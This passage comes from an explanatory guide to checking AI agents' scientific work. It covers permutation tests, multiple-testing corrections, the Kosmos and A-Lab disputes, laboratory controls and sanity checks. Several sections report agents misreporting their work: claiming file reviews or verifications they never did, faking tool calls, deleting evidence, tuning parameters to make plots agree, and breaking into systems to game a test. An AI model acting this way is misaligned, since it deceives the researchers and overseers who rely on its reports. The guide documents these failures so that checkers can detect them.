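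ScientistOne misdescribed only one method. It wrote that a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" used a language model to guide its search, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. Google's announcement of the work, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), uses the same phrase as an example of what the competing systems wrote, although the paper reports it as ScientistOne's.

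### Steps that agents report but did not take

Coding agents usually finish a job with a short report to the developer. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such reports from real projects with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). The paper also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated the results of work the agent had actually done, while only 13 (4%) misstated what the agent had done or when. One agent tested a plugin's start-up with a simulated client and reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Another ran a code-checking tool, kept only the line of output showing that the tool had finished, and reported "All clean". The equivalent in an experiment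 would be reporting that a sensor is calibrated because the calibration program ran.

Agents also claim to have read files they never opened. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files small enough for each model to process in full. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it.

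| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% |
| Missed at least one file and admitted it | 13% |
| Missed at least one file and did not mention it | 19% |
| Missed at least one file and claimed a complete review | 36% |

Four in five of the incomplete reviews were therefore misleading, with rates ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Six of the models opened more files when they had to share the work among subagents, but at least 83% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. These rates may be higher than in everyday use, because Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

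Laboratories describe similar failures in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours the company found in coding work, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reviews the failures in that model's card. In one, the model said it was monitoring proposed code changes when it was not. In another, it made up a verification of which model a transcript came from.

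Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of tests, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. But in the file reviews, Fable 5 still misled the reader in 40 of its 53 incomplete runs, so its honesty seems to depend heavily on the task. Anthropic describes the newer Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models" because it more often follows instructions to state things it knows are false.

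Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* found nine unsupported final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. A checker with limited time should therefore start with claims such as "all tests passed" and "every well was analysed".

A trace can also show that an agent got a correct result in the wrong way. *AgentSpy* (2026), a system for observing what agents do, found two tasks in which an agent had run a ready-made solution instead of calculating the answer.

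The trace has to come from software that the agent cannot alter. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in folders containing a planted file that could run in place of a normal software library. One agent reported that the file had never run, but independent logs recorded 19 runs. Other agents deleted or overwrote the evidence the file had left. Smyth and colleagues also cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR examined agents that broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face while trying to game a test, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls.

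A model can do some of the checking if it has a good log and specific instructions. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra a list of the kinds of false claim to look for and has it compare each claim in a report with the record of the work. FaithDetector caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were right. With only a general request to find unfaithful claims, GPT-6 Astra caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were right. The list may not explain the whole gain, because the two set-ups differed in other ways too. The labels used to score the detector also came from the team that built it, and its accuracy on laboratory work is unknown.

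### A checking order for one hour

| Minutes | What to do |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Confirm that the code, raw data, output files and trace are all there. Start a re-run in a clean environment and leave it running. |
| 5–15 | Find the three numbers that matter most to the conclusion in the output files. Check that the final version of the code produced them. |
| 15–25 | Count the data points and the runs. Compare both counts with the plan and the report. |
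| 25–40 | Read the main part of the code beside the method section. Look for invented data, discarded data and fallback values. |
| 40–50 | Find the point in the trace where the agent chose its main result. Check what it had already seen and what it rejected. |
| 50–60 | Compare the re-run with the report. Then pick one step that the agent says it completed and find it in the trace. |

In the manganese experiment, the trace should show whether the agent removed the two wells before or after it compared the groups. Rerunning the analysis with both wells included takes only a minute. If the difference falls from 12% to 3%, the conclusion depends on whether those wells were contaminated, and somebody has to examine the plate.

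## Testing whether a reported effect is real

Suppose the plate confirms that the two wells were contaminated, and the re-run gives 12% again. The report is then honest and the analysis correct, but manganese may still have no effect. No two groups of wells grow at exactly the same rate, so some difference would have appeared even without manganese. The checker needs to know how large a difference chance produces on such a plate, and whether something other than manganese could have caused the 12% difference.

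### Null comparisons

A null comparison measures what chance can do. It runs the same analysis on random or shuffled data, where the claimed effect can't exist, and compares the results with the reported one. For the 16 wells without manganese and the 16 with the most, it has five steps:

1. Calculate the real difference in average growth rate between the two groups, which is 12%.
2. Shuffle the labels "manganese" and "no manganese" at random among the 32 wells, leaving the readings alone.
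3. Repeat the whole analysis with the new labels and record the difference.
4. Do this 9,999 times.
5. Count the shuffles that gave a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{N + 1}$$

where *N* is the number of shuffles and *b* is the count from the last step. If 30 of the 9,999 shuffles gave 12% or more, *p* is 31/10,000, or 0.0031. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real labels as one more possible arrangement, so the p-value can never be zero.

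A p-value of 0.0031 means that if the labels were meaningless, a difference at least this large would occur about three times in 1,000. It is not the probability that the finding is false, which also depends on how plausible the effect was before the test and how many other effects the agent tried.

Very small experiments can't pass this test. Six wells can be assigned to two groups of three in only 20 ways, and swapping the two groups gives a difference of the same size, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.1, however strong the effect.

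For each shuffle, the program has to repeat every choice the agent made. If the agent tried six ways of fitting the growth curves and kept the one that gave the largest difference, the program must try all six on each shuffled plate and keep the one that gives the largest difference. The same applies if the agent compared five manganese concentrations with zero and reported the largest difference, because a difference of 12% may be rare in any one comparison but common as the largest of five.

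Shuffling also can't separate the effect of manganese from the effect of anything that varied with it. The outer wells of a plate lose water fastest, so if the robot put all the manganese there, evaporation could cause the 12% difference. The p-value would still be small, because the two groups do differ. Assigning the wells at random before the experiment prevents this, but later analysis can't fully correct a bad layout.

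### Many attempts

An agent can run analyses, and so produce chance findings, faster than anyone can read them. Many fields treat a p-value below 0.05 as a sign of an effect. An agent that tests 200 effects, none of them real, will get an average of 200 × 0.05 = 10 results below that level. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting none is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. If the tests overlap, for example because they use many of the same genes, the average is still 10, but some runs will produce far more and others hardly any.

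Usually some of the effects are real. Suppose 20 of the 200 are, and the tests detect 80% of those. The agent will report 16 real effects and 180 × 0.05 = 9 false ones, so 36% of its findings will be false even though it made no mistakes.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 200 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.00025, which keeps the chance of even one false finding at 5% or less. This threshold also rejects many weak but real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the share of false findings instead. It puts the p-values in order, from smallest to largest, and looks for the last one that is no larger than

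$$\frac{k}{m} \times q$$

where *k* is its place in the order, *m* is the number of tests and *q* is the share of false findings that the researcher will tolerate. It accepts that result and all those before it. With 200 tests and a tolerance of 10%, the twelfth-smallest p-value would have to be 0.006 or less. If it is, and no later one passes, the researcher accepts 12 findings and should expect about one to be false.

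Testing on fresh data is better still. If the agent retests its ten chance findings on new measurements at the 5% level, on average only 0.5 of them will be significant again.

All the corrections depend on knowing how many tests the agent ran. A reader can get this number from the trace but may not find it in the finished paper, because some AI research systems report only the result they selected.

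### Two evaluations of Kosmos

An AI agent can attempt many analyses in a single run. Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a broad objective and works in cycles for up to 12 hours, with some agents analysing the data while others search the literature. It then condenses the run into three or four reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system reads, on average, 1,500 papers and launches its data-analysis agent 166 times per run. If each launch tested one effect that didn't exist, about eight of those effects would look significant at the 5% level.

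To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports. Independent scientists checked each one with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing Kosmos's code or the papers it cited. Only one set of counts fits the published percentages:

| Kind of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
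| Synthesis, which interprets the two together | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

At the overall rate, a report with 50 statements would contain about ten errors. These errors may not be minor, because synthesis statements were wrong most often, and a report's conclusions are usually synthesis statements. The figure for synthesis is also the least certain, since it is based on only 19 statements, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

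One of Kosmos's successes shows the problem with synthesis. It analysed brain chemistry in mice whose bodies had cooled, and its estimates for the 15 most altered substances almost exactly matched those of an unpublished human analysis. It concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, as the human researchers had also proposed. But it also ruled out the possibility that the brains were making new ones from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not settle this, because the data showed how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it.

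A statement counted as accurate if another scientist could reproduce it, and anyone who analyses the same dataset can reproduce a chance pattern in it. So even the 85.5% accuracy for data analysis doesn't mean that 85.5% of the effects were real.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, took three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced about the effects of radiation and tested whether randomly chosen genes would do as well as the ones it had named. This is a better test than comparing the named genes' effect with zero, because the activity of many genes rises and falls together. In cancer, for example, many random groups of genes predict how patients will fare because they reflect how fast the tumour cells are dividing.

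| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Random genes or groups that did as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through the gene p53 | 4 cell lines | Rank correlation −0.40 | 75.6% | False |
| Activity of the gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation turns one group of genes down | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
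| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation turns another group up | The same 16 | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% | Supported |
| Average activity of 12 genes predicts when prostate cancer returns after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.66% | Uncertain |

The OGT and CDO1 claims were two halves of one hypothesis. Nusrat and Nusrat count that hypothesis as the one success among the three because of the CDO1 claim.

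Calling the claim about DNA repair "false" is too strong, because four cell lines are too few to test it properly. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, and 18 of these (75%) give a rank correlation at least as far from zero as 0.40. The random genes gave almost exactly the same percentage. A perfect correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance in 2 of the 24 rankings (8%). The data don't support Kosmos's claim, but they don't show that the opposite is true either.

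The prostate cancer claim passed one test and failed another. The first test used concordance, which is roughly the share of pairs of patients in which the one with the higher score relapsed first, so guessing gives 0.5. Kosmos's genes had a concordance of 0.613, and only 1.66% of 5,000 random groups of 12 genes reached that. Nusrat and Nusrat also tested the hazard ratio, which measures how much the risk of relapse rises with each unit of the score. Kosmos's genes had a ratio of 2.46, with a conventional p-value of 0.007 that most readers would have accepted as strong evidence, but 37% of the random groups had effects at least as large. Concordance is probably the fairer comparison, because a score that varies little between patients can have a large hazard ratio without predicting relapse any better.

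The test of CDO1 has a different weakness, which is that it may be circular. Of 10,000 random genes, 39 did at least as well as CDO1. But if Kosmos chose CDO1 because it stood out in these 16 cell lines, it was bound to stand out again when Nusrat and Nusrat tested the same 16. They suggest that Kosmos also drew on the literature about metabolism and stress, which would make the choice less circular, and they acknowledge that hypotheses like these ideally need new data. CDO1 is a promising lead, but someone needs to measure it in other cell lines before it can be called a discovery.

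Nusrat and Nusrat recommend restating each claim so that a test could refute it, choosing a test that addresses the claim directly, building a suitable null comparison, and setting the threshold for each verdict. The threshold should be chosen before anyone sees the results. They made five comparisons with random genes, the four in the table above and the one for the hazard ratio. A Bonferroni correction would set the threshold at 0.01, which CDO1 would meet but the concordance result would not.

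### Whether agents respond to evidence

A researcher can also ask an agent to run its own null comparisons and drop the claims that fail. This works only if the agent revises its conclusions when the evidence contradicts them. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that agents often fail to make such revisions.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on problems in eight areas, such as simulating molecules and working out which ions are in a solution. They labelled each step in 619 of the traces, for example as stating a hypothesis, testing it or revising a belief. In 68% of these traces, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis and never tested it. In 26%, it revised a belief because of contrary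 evidence, and in only 7% did it use several independent tests to check one hypothesis.

The 68% may be less serious than it sounds, because one ignored result is enough to count a trace, so long traces have more chances to qualify. The rate was highest, at 82%, in routine work such as running simulations, where an agent can often skip an intermediate result without harm. The 60% rate in problems that required testing hypotheses is more worrying. The 26% is a share of all traces, including any in which the agent's first idea was right and nothing contradicted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling and was also one of the three models tested, along with GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b. All three are old by the standards of late 2026.

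Better instructions may not be enough to fix the problem. Ríos-García and colleagues compared two ways of connecting models to their tools and found that this choice accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, while the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%. They also found that giving agents the opening steps of an earlier successful attempt helped with routine work, but on harder problems agents improved only when given nearly the whole solution.

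*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) found a similar weakness by giving agents biological datasets in three versions: the original, one without the evidence for the correct answer, and one with that evidence reversed. Changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as renaming the genes, altered the agents' answers no more often than rerunning the agents did. Without the evidence, agents based on Claude noticed that something was missing but often gave the original answer anyway, and still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. Reversing the evidence often didn't change their answers either. The main comparison covered only 22 tasks, so the exact percentage matters less than the overall pattern.

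Anyone running an experiment can do the same with their own agent. In the manganese experiment, the researcher could give the agent the real readings and 20 copies with shuffled labels, without revealing which is which. At the 5% significance level, chance should produce an effect in about one of the 20 copies. If the agent finds that manganese works in 15 of the shuffled copies, its conclusion comes from its expectations rather than the readings.

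*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) tested agents that had to restore a faulty system and explain what had gone wrong. They often fixed the system without finding the cause, though in most sessions they had already collected the evidence that would have identified it. They couldn't work out for themselves what each possible cause predicted. Once they were told, they could find the decisive observation in a full record of the experiment. They could also interpret a single result correctly and revise a hypothesis in response. The tests don't show how often this failure happens in real biology.

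If the same is true of laboratory work, a specialist could help a great deal by writing down the predictions before the run. For three explanations of the manganese result, they might be:

| Possible cause | Difference at 30 °C | Wells with manganese but no bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| The bacteria lack manganese as a nutrient | Remains | Stay clear |
| Manganese relieves heat stress | Disappears | Stay clear |
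| Manganese forms particles that cloud the liquid | Remains | Turn cloudy |

The two extra measurements separate all three explanations, whereas repeating the original experiment a hundred times would separate none of them.

There is some evidence that a fixed format for recording beliefs helps agents too. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent had to assign each hypothesis a probability when proposing it and again after testing it. The agent generated 10 to 20 hypotheses for each of three tasks and reached a verdict on every one. After seeing the evidence, it raised some probabilities from below 50% to above 50% and lowered others from above 50% to below. This shows that an agent can revise its recorded beliefs, but not that the revisions were correct. Its most common verdict was "supported", which should be treated with some suspicion, as with any system that tests its own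 ideas.

### A-Lab and the identification of new materials

Physical experiments produce new data, so they can expose chance findings that reanalyzing an old dataset can't. They also add a source of error, because a person or program has to decide what caused the signal an instrument recorded. The best-known dispute about an AI-run laboratory was mainly about how to interpret such signals.

At A-Lab, part of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, robots mix and heat powders and take an X-ray measurement of the product. Software uses the measurement to judge whether the recipe worked, and changes the recipe if it did not. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes 17 days of operation. A-Lab attempted 58 compounds that had existed only as computer predictions, and apparently made 41 of them (71%).

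A-Lab's software identified the products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, which depend on how its atoms are arranged, so a powder gives a pattern of peaks. In a Rietveld refinement, a program calculates the pattern that a proposed crystal would give, then adjusts details such as the spacing of the atoms until the calculated and measured patterns match as closely as possible. A-Lab automated this work, and its critics disputed its conclusions about what the powders were. The powders and the measured patterns were real, and the critics didn't accuse a language model of making anything up.

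Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised the problem on social media within days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, then set out the full case. Palgrave and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University led the work. It concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials at all. Of the 36 products that the original paper classed as full successes, including two that needed human help, 35 had at least one of four problems:

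| Problem | Products affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit was not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted arrangement | 24 |
| A standard database already listed the compound | 3 |

The most common problem was that the software didn't account for disorder. When a crystal contains two similar metals, their atoms may alternate in a regular pattern (ordered) or share the same positions at random (disordered). The prediction database contained only ordered structures, because disordered ones are much harder to calculate. Many of A-Lab's targets were therefore ordered versions of compounds that chemists had already made in disordered form, and the software didn't check whether A-Lab had made the known version instead.

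One target, Mg₃NiO₄, contained magnesium and nickel in a regular arrangement, which should produce an extra peak at about 21°. The measured pattern lacked that peak. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide also mix freely, and as the share of nickel rises, the width of the crystal's repeating unit shrinks steadily from 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. A-Lab's product measured 4.203, about a quarter of the way along that range. An ordinary mixture with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom should give that width, and chemists have studied such mixtures for years.

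In other cases X-rays couldn't have settled the question. One target contained lead, tin and antimony. Tin and antimony atoms have 50 and 51 electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the predicted compound's pattern is nearly identical to that of a known disordered compound related to the pigment Naples yellow.

Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material has to rule out known ones. If known compounds explain the measurement equally well, there is no reason to invoke a new one. Known compounds serve the same purpose here as shuffled labels in a null comparison. A-Lab's software instead looked for evidence that the lab had made its target, and a flexible model can usually find some.

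The critics didn't have the original measurements, so they reconstructed the patterns from published graphs. They don't claim that their alternative fits are final.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the compounds. Chemistry World (2024) quotes him as conceding that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples". He wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not what the best human could do outside it.

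In a correction *Nature* published later, Szymanski and colleagues explain that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the X-ray diffraction patterns by hand, and outside reviewers checked the work. Szymanski and colleagues confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive from diffraction alone. These are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined. The correction also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake, and the paper's title now ends in "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

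The correction settles the argument about novelty in the critics' favour, but it doesn't fully settle whether A-Lab identified its products correctly. A-Lab's team stands by 36 identifications, whereas the critics saw no evidence for the predicted arrangement of atoms in most of the products they examined. Both sides could be right about a given powder if A-Lab's team counts a compound as correct when it has the right elements in the right proportions, and the critics also require the right arrangement.

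Errors that stop an experiment are easier to deal with than wrong identifications, which let it continue. A-Lab still runs overnight, at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026). If a rack jams or a powder runs out, the robots halt and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely.

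An agent can recover from a factual error that leads to an obvious failure. *Qumus* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic laboratory at Princeton that uses adhesive tape to peel off crystal layers a few atoms thick. While the system was preparing boron nitride, one of its agents recorded the material as graphene, and the run yielded nothing usable. The system detected the failure, prepared a new sample and succeeded. If the mislabelled run had yielded what looked like a good flake, the system would not have had this reason to check again.

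### Google's laboratory results

Google's Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, are more cautious than the first A-Lab paper, which used software that drew conclusions about atomic arrangement too quickly. They connected Co-Scientist, a group of agents based on the Gemini model, to a partly automated reactor that grows thin materials from vapour. The agents designed a safer way to make MXenes, a family of layered materials. The product was layered and shared important structural features with a known MXene, but the researchers write that further experiments are needed to confirm how its atoms are arranged.

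Gemini also adapted recipes to the laboratory's equipment for three known semiconductors, each a single layer of molecules thick. All three grew on the first attempt. Other laboratories have made these materials many times, so there are good reference measurements for comparison, which makes misidentification less likely. However, three successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a system that succeeded only 40% of the time would still get three in a row about one time in 16.

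A control overturned an apparent success in another Google laboratory, which the company introduced in *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*. The Chinese news report *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang Mengran, 2026) describes how agents designed molecules, had a robot test them and used the results to plan the next round. In one round, involving the protein myoglobin, the system appeared to have found a better molecule, but a control showed that the molecule didn't recognise its target. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Without the control, it would have gone on improving molecules for the wrong property. People still reviewed the designs and supervised the robot.

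### Laboratory controls

Four kinds of control catch most of the measurement errors that an agent can't find in its own data. None is new or specific to AI, but an agent may leave them out unless the plan requires them.

| Control | In the manganese experiment | Error it exposes | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration standard | Samples with known numbers of bacteria | A sensor that has drifted or can't measure dense cultures | A faulty standard |
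| Blank | Medium with manganese but no bacteria | Cloudiness from the manganese or the medium | Anything that happens only when bacteria are present |
| Replicates | The same test on cultures grown separately | Chance variation, or a fluke in one culture | A fault that affects every culture equally |
| Second measurement method | Counting the cells under a microscope | A signal that doesn't mean what the agent assumed | A fault in the samples themselves |

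Calibration standards have to span the range of the experiment. If the sensor reads correctly for thin cultures but stops responding to dense ones, a fast-growing culture will seem to slow down earlier than it does. An agent that checked only one thin sample would truthfully report that it had calibrated the sensor.

Subtracting a blank, the reading from medium without bacteria, can remove an apparent effect entirely. Suppose that after five hours the wells with manganese read 0.30 on the sensor's scale and the others read 0.27, a difference of 11%. If the blank reads 0.05 with manganese and 0.02 without, subtracting it leaves 0.25 in both cases, so there was no extra growth. Subtracting the same blank from every well would have left the difference in place, so each manganese concentration needs its own blank.

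Replicates are the control people most often miscount. If the 16 wells at each concentration all came from one flask of bacteria, they are 16 measurements of one culture, not 16 independent experiments. Suppose the true effect of manganese varies between cultures with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and each well adds 4 points of random scatter. Averaging over 16 wells reduces the scatter to 4/√16 = 1 point, so the agent would report an effect of 12% give or take 1. But the uncertainty about the effect on bacteria of this kind also includes the variation between cultures, so it is √(8² + 1²), or about 8 points. Using four wells from each of four cultures takes the same space on the plate and cuts the uncertainty to √(8²/4 + 1²), or about 4 points.

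The same mistake can spoil a null comparison. Shuffling labels among wells from a single flask may give a tiny p-value, but this result shows only that manganese affected that flask. To support a claim about the strain, the researcher needs to test several cultures and treat each as one unit in the analysis.

Testing several doses also helps, because a real effect, unlike a random error, usually changes with the dose in a recognisable way. Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests proteins, did this for Anthropic when it measured proteins that versions of Claude had designed to bind to 16 targets. The laboratory used five concentrations of each target and measured everything twice. Its staff didn't know which model had designed which protein, so they couldn't favour one, even unconsciously. The company reports that 95% of the designs "expressed", meaning that it could produce the protein. A protein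 that expresses may still not bind to its target, so the company had to measure binding separately.

A second method is worth using when its result would differ if a rival explanation were true. Cloudiness depends on the size of the cells as well as their number, so manganese might make a culture cloudier by enlarging the bacteria without making them multiply faster. A microscope would reveal this error, while a second cloudiness sensor would repeat it. For products like A-Lab's, many scientific societies expect a measurement of composition as well as a diffraction pattern. The composition measurement would show whether the powder contained the right elements, although it couldn't distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered one with the same ingredients.

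Analysing the same readings twice takes less work than taking new ones, but it tests less. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026), an agent ran an instrument that separates and weighs molecules, and ranked several chemicals by how well they produced a dye. A conventional program that measured the peaks in the data gave the same ranking, and chemists agreed with the agent's reading of the signals and its list of failed experiments. This is good evidence that the agent interpreted the data correctly. But if the instrument had been out of calibration, they could all have agreed and the ranking could still have been wrong.

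## What a specialist checks, and what specialists miss

If a chemist knows that a reaction can produce at most 5 milligrams of dye and the agent reports 40, she knows there is a mistake. She may suspect that an instrument is out of calibration, even without testing it. This is a sanity check, a quick test by someone who knows the field of whether a result is possible and plausible. It can expose an error that the code, the logs and the report all share, because it compares the result with knowledge from outside the run. But it depends on the specialist's knowledge and judgment, and a confident answer from a model can sway even an expert.

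### Seven sanity checks

| Check | Question | In the manganese experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Does every quantity have the right units? | The sensor takes a reading every ten minutes. A program that treats each interval as an hour turns a growth rate of 0.50 per hour into 0.083. |
| Order of magnitude | Is the number roughly the right size? | At 0.50 per hour the bacteria double every 83 minutes, which is plausible. At 50 per hour they would double every 50 seconds. |
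| Limiting cases | What happens when a quantity is zero or very large? | At a high enough dose manganese is toxic, so a formula in which growth keeps rising with the dose must fail somewhere. |
| Conservation laws | Does anything appear from nowhere? | The new cells can't contain more carbon than the medium supplied. |
| Established results | Does the experiment reproduce what is already known? | If the published rate for this strain is 0.80 per hour, untreated wells at 0.50 are growing too slowly. The incubator may be too warm. |
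| Behaviour away from the tuned point | Does a formula work under conditions that the agent didn't fit it to? | A formula fitted at one concentration should predict growth at another. |
| Meaning of each correction | What does each adjustment stand for? | Multiplying every reading by 1.08 needs a reason, such as a measured drift in the sensor. |

The units check matters even when the result is a percentage. If the program makes both growth rates six times too small, manganese still appears to raise the rate by 12%. Comparing the groups won't reveal the mistake, so someone has to check each group's growth rate.

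A wrong formula can pass a test. Suppose the true law is *y* = 2*x*², and the agent has one reference value, *y* = 18 at *x* = 3. The agent fits the formula *y* = 6*x*, which matches that value.

| *x* | True value, 2*x*² | Agent's formula, 6*x* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 3.1 | 19.22 | 18.6 |
| 5 | 50 | 30 |

The formula passes the known-answer test at *x* = 3 and the limiting-case test at *x* = 0. Its relative error is 3/*x* − 1, so it would pass a test with a 5% tolerance anywhere between about *x* = 2.86 and *x* = 3.16. At *x* = 5 it is 40% too low.

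Asking what the 6 means exposes the error without more data. If *y* is the area of a floor twice as long as it is wide, and *x* is the width in metres, then 6*x* is the area of a floor that is always 6 metres long. The 6 is 2 × 3, the true coefficient multiplied by the width at which the agent fitted the formula. At a width of 4, the agent would have got 8.

### A physics paper in two weeks

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, spent the last two weeks of December 2025 supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a new calculation. Anthropic published his account in March 2026. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron-positron collision. The usual approximations break down at one point in its distribution, called the Sudakov shoulder, and Schwartz wanted to correct the prediction there. He chose a problem he was confident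 he could solve himself so that he could check every step. He gave Claude only written instructions and never edited its files or pasted in his own calculations.

Claude, GPT and Gemini each proposed a plan, and Claude broke the merged version into 102 tasks in seven stages. It kept a separate file of notes for each task so it could look up earlier results instead of remembering them. It finished 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage, then announced it was ready for the second. After three days it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. The draft looked professional, and the plots matched expectations.

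Schwartz then read it properly and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree. After several days of corrections, Claude produced a plot with an uncertainty band, which shows how far a prediction might be off. The plot looked just as a physicist would hope, but Claude had left out one of the three sources of uncertainty Schwartz had specified because it decided that source was too large. It had then altered the curve to make it smoother.

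A more serious error was in the factorization formula, which splits the calculation into parts that a physicist can work out separately. Everything later in the paper depended on this formula. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it, and it looked so natural that Schwartz didn't notice the error at first. He needed hours to confirm that the formula was wrong. Claude then fixed it after a short instruction to derive the missing part from first principles.

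Claude also reported that it had "verified" results it hadn't checked. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that the paper's formulas reduced to simpler known ones, it wrote verification documents containing coefficients that were nowhere in the paper. It tended to stop looking after finding one error, so he kept asking until it found no more. It also didn't work out which checks to make, so Schwartz had to name standard ones, such as whether the answer stays the same when an arbitrary energy scale changes. Each check exposed mistakes. Claude could do one in about five minutes, while a student who didn't know how might take two weeks.

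Schwartz then had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations. They caught errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong. But Schwartz found a few places where all three models had missed the same terms. None could correctly apply a standard convention for removing infinities, so a stray log(4π) remained. Models often share mistakes, as "Asking the model again and asking other models" describes, and only someone who knew the convention could have caught this one.

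Claude produced 110 drafts, compiled an old Fortran program, ran the simulations and did most of the algebra. The finished paper contains a new factorization theorem, and other physicists are using it. Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student, and that Claude made his research ten times faster. The project took two weeks with Claude, and three to five months is 6.5 to 11 times as long, so ten is near the top of the range. The comparison with a student is less useful, because a student would also have learned physics.

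The supervisor could have done the whole calculation himself, which is true of few agents' supervisors, so the human check was more likely than usual to catch mistakes. He still missed the error in the central formula on his first reading.

### A correction that passed every known-answer test

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, records in more detail who fixed what. A physicist supervised Claude Code over 12 working days and 57 sessions while it wrote CLAX-PT, a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. The known-answer tests used results from CLASS-PT, an established program, as the correct answers.

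Nguyen lists 15 events that needed attention. The agent resolved ten alone, mostly mistakes in copying formulas or conventions from the older program. The physicist sped up the resolution of two others by noticing that some numbers were the wrong size, although the curves had the right shape. The agent could not resolve the remaining three. These counts are approximate, because the ten include one event that was not a success, in which the agent introduced a faulty correction, and because Nguyen relied partly on memory to decide who deserved credit for each fix.

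The longest delay came from a wrong assumption in the program's design. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, and the movement of matter has since blurred this pattern. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance partly from its motion, so the blurring looks stronger along the line of sight than across it. Its strength is

$$\Sigma^2(\mu) = \big[1 + f(2+f)\mu^2\big]\sigma_v^2 + f^2\mu^2(\mu^2-1)\,\sigma_{\text{BAO}}^2$$

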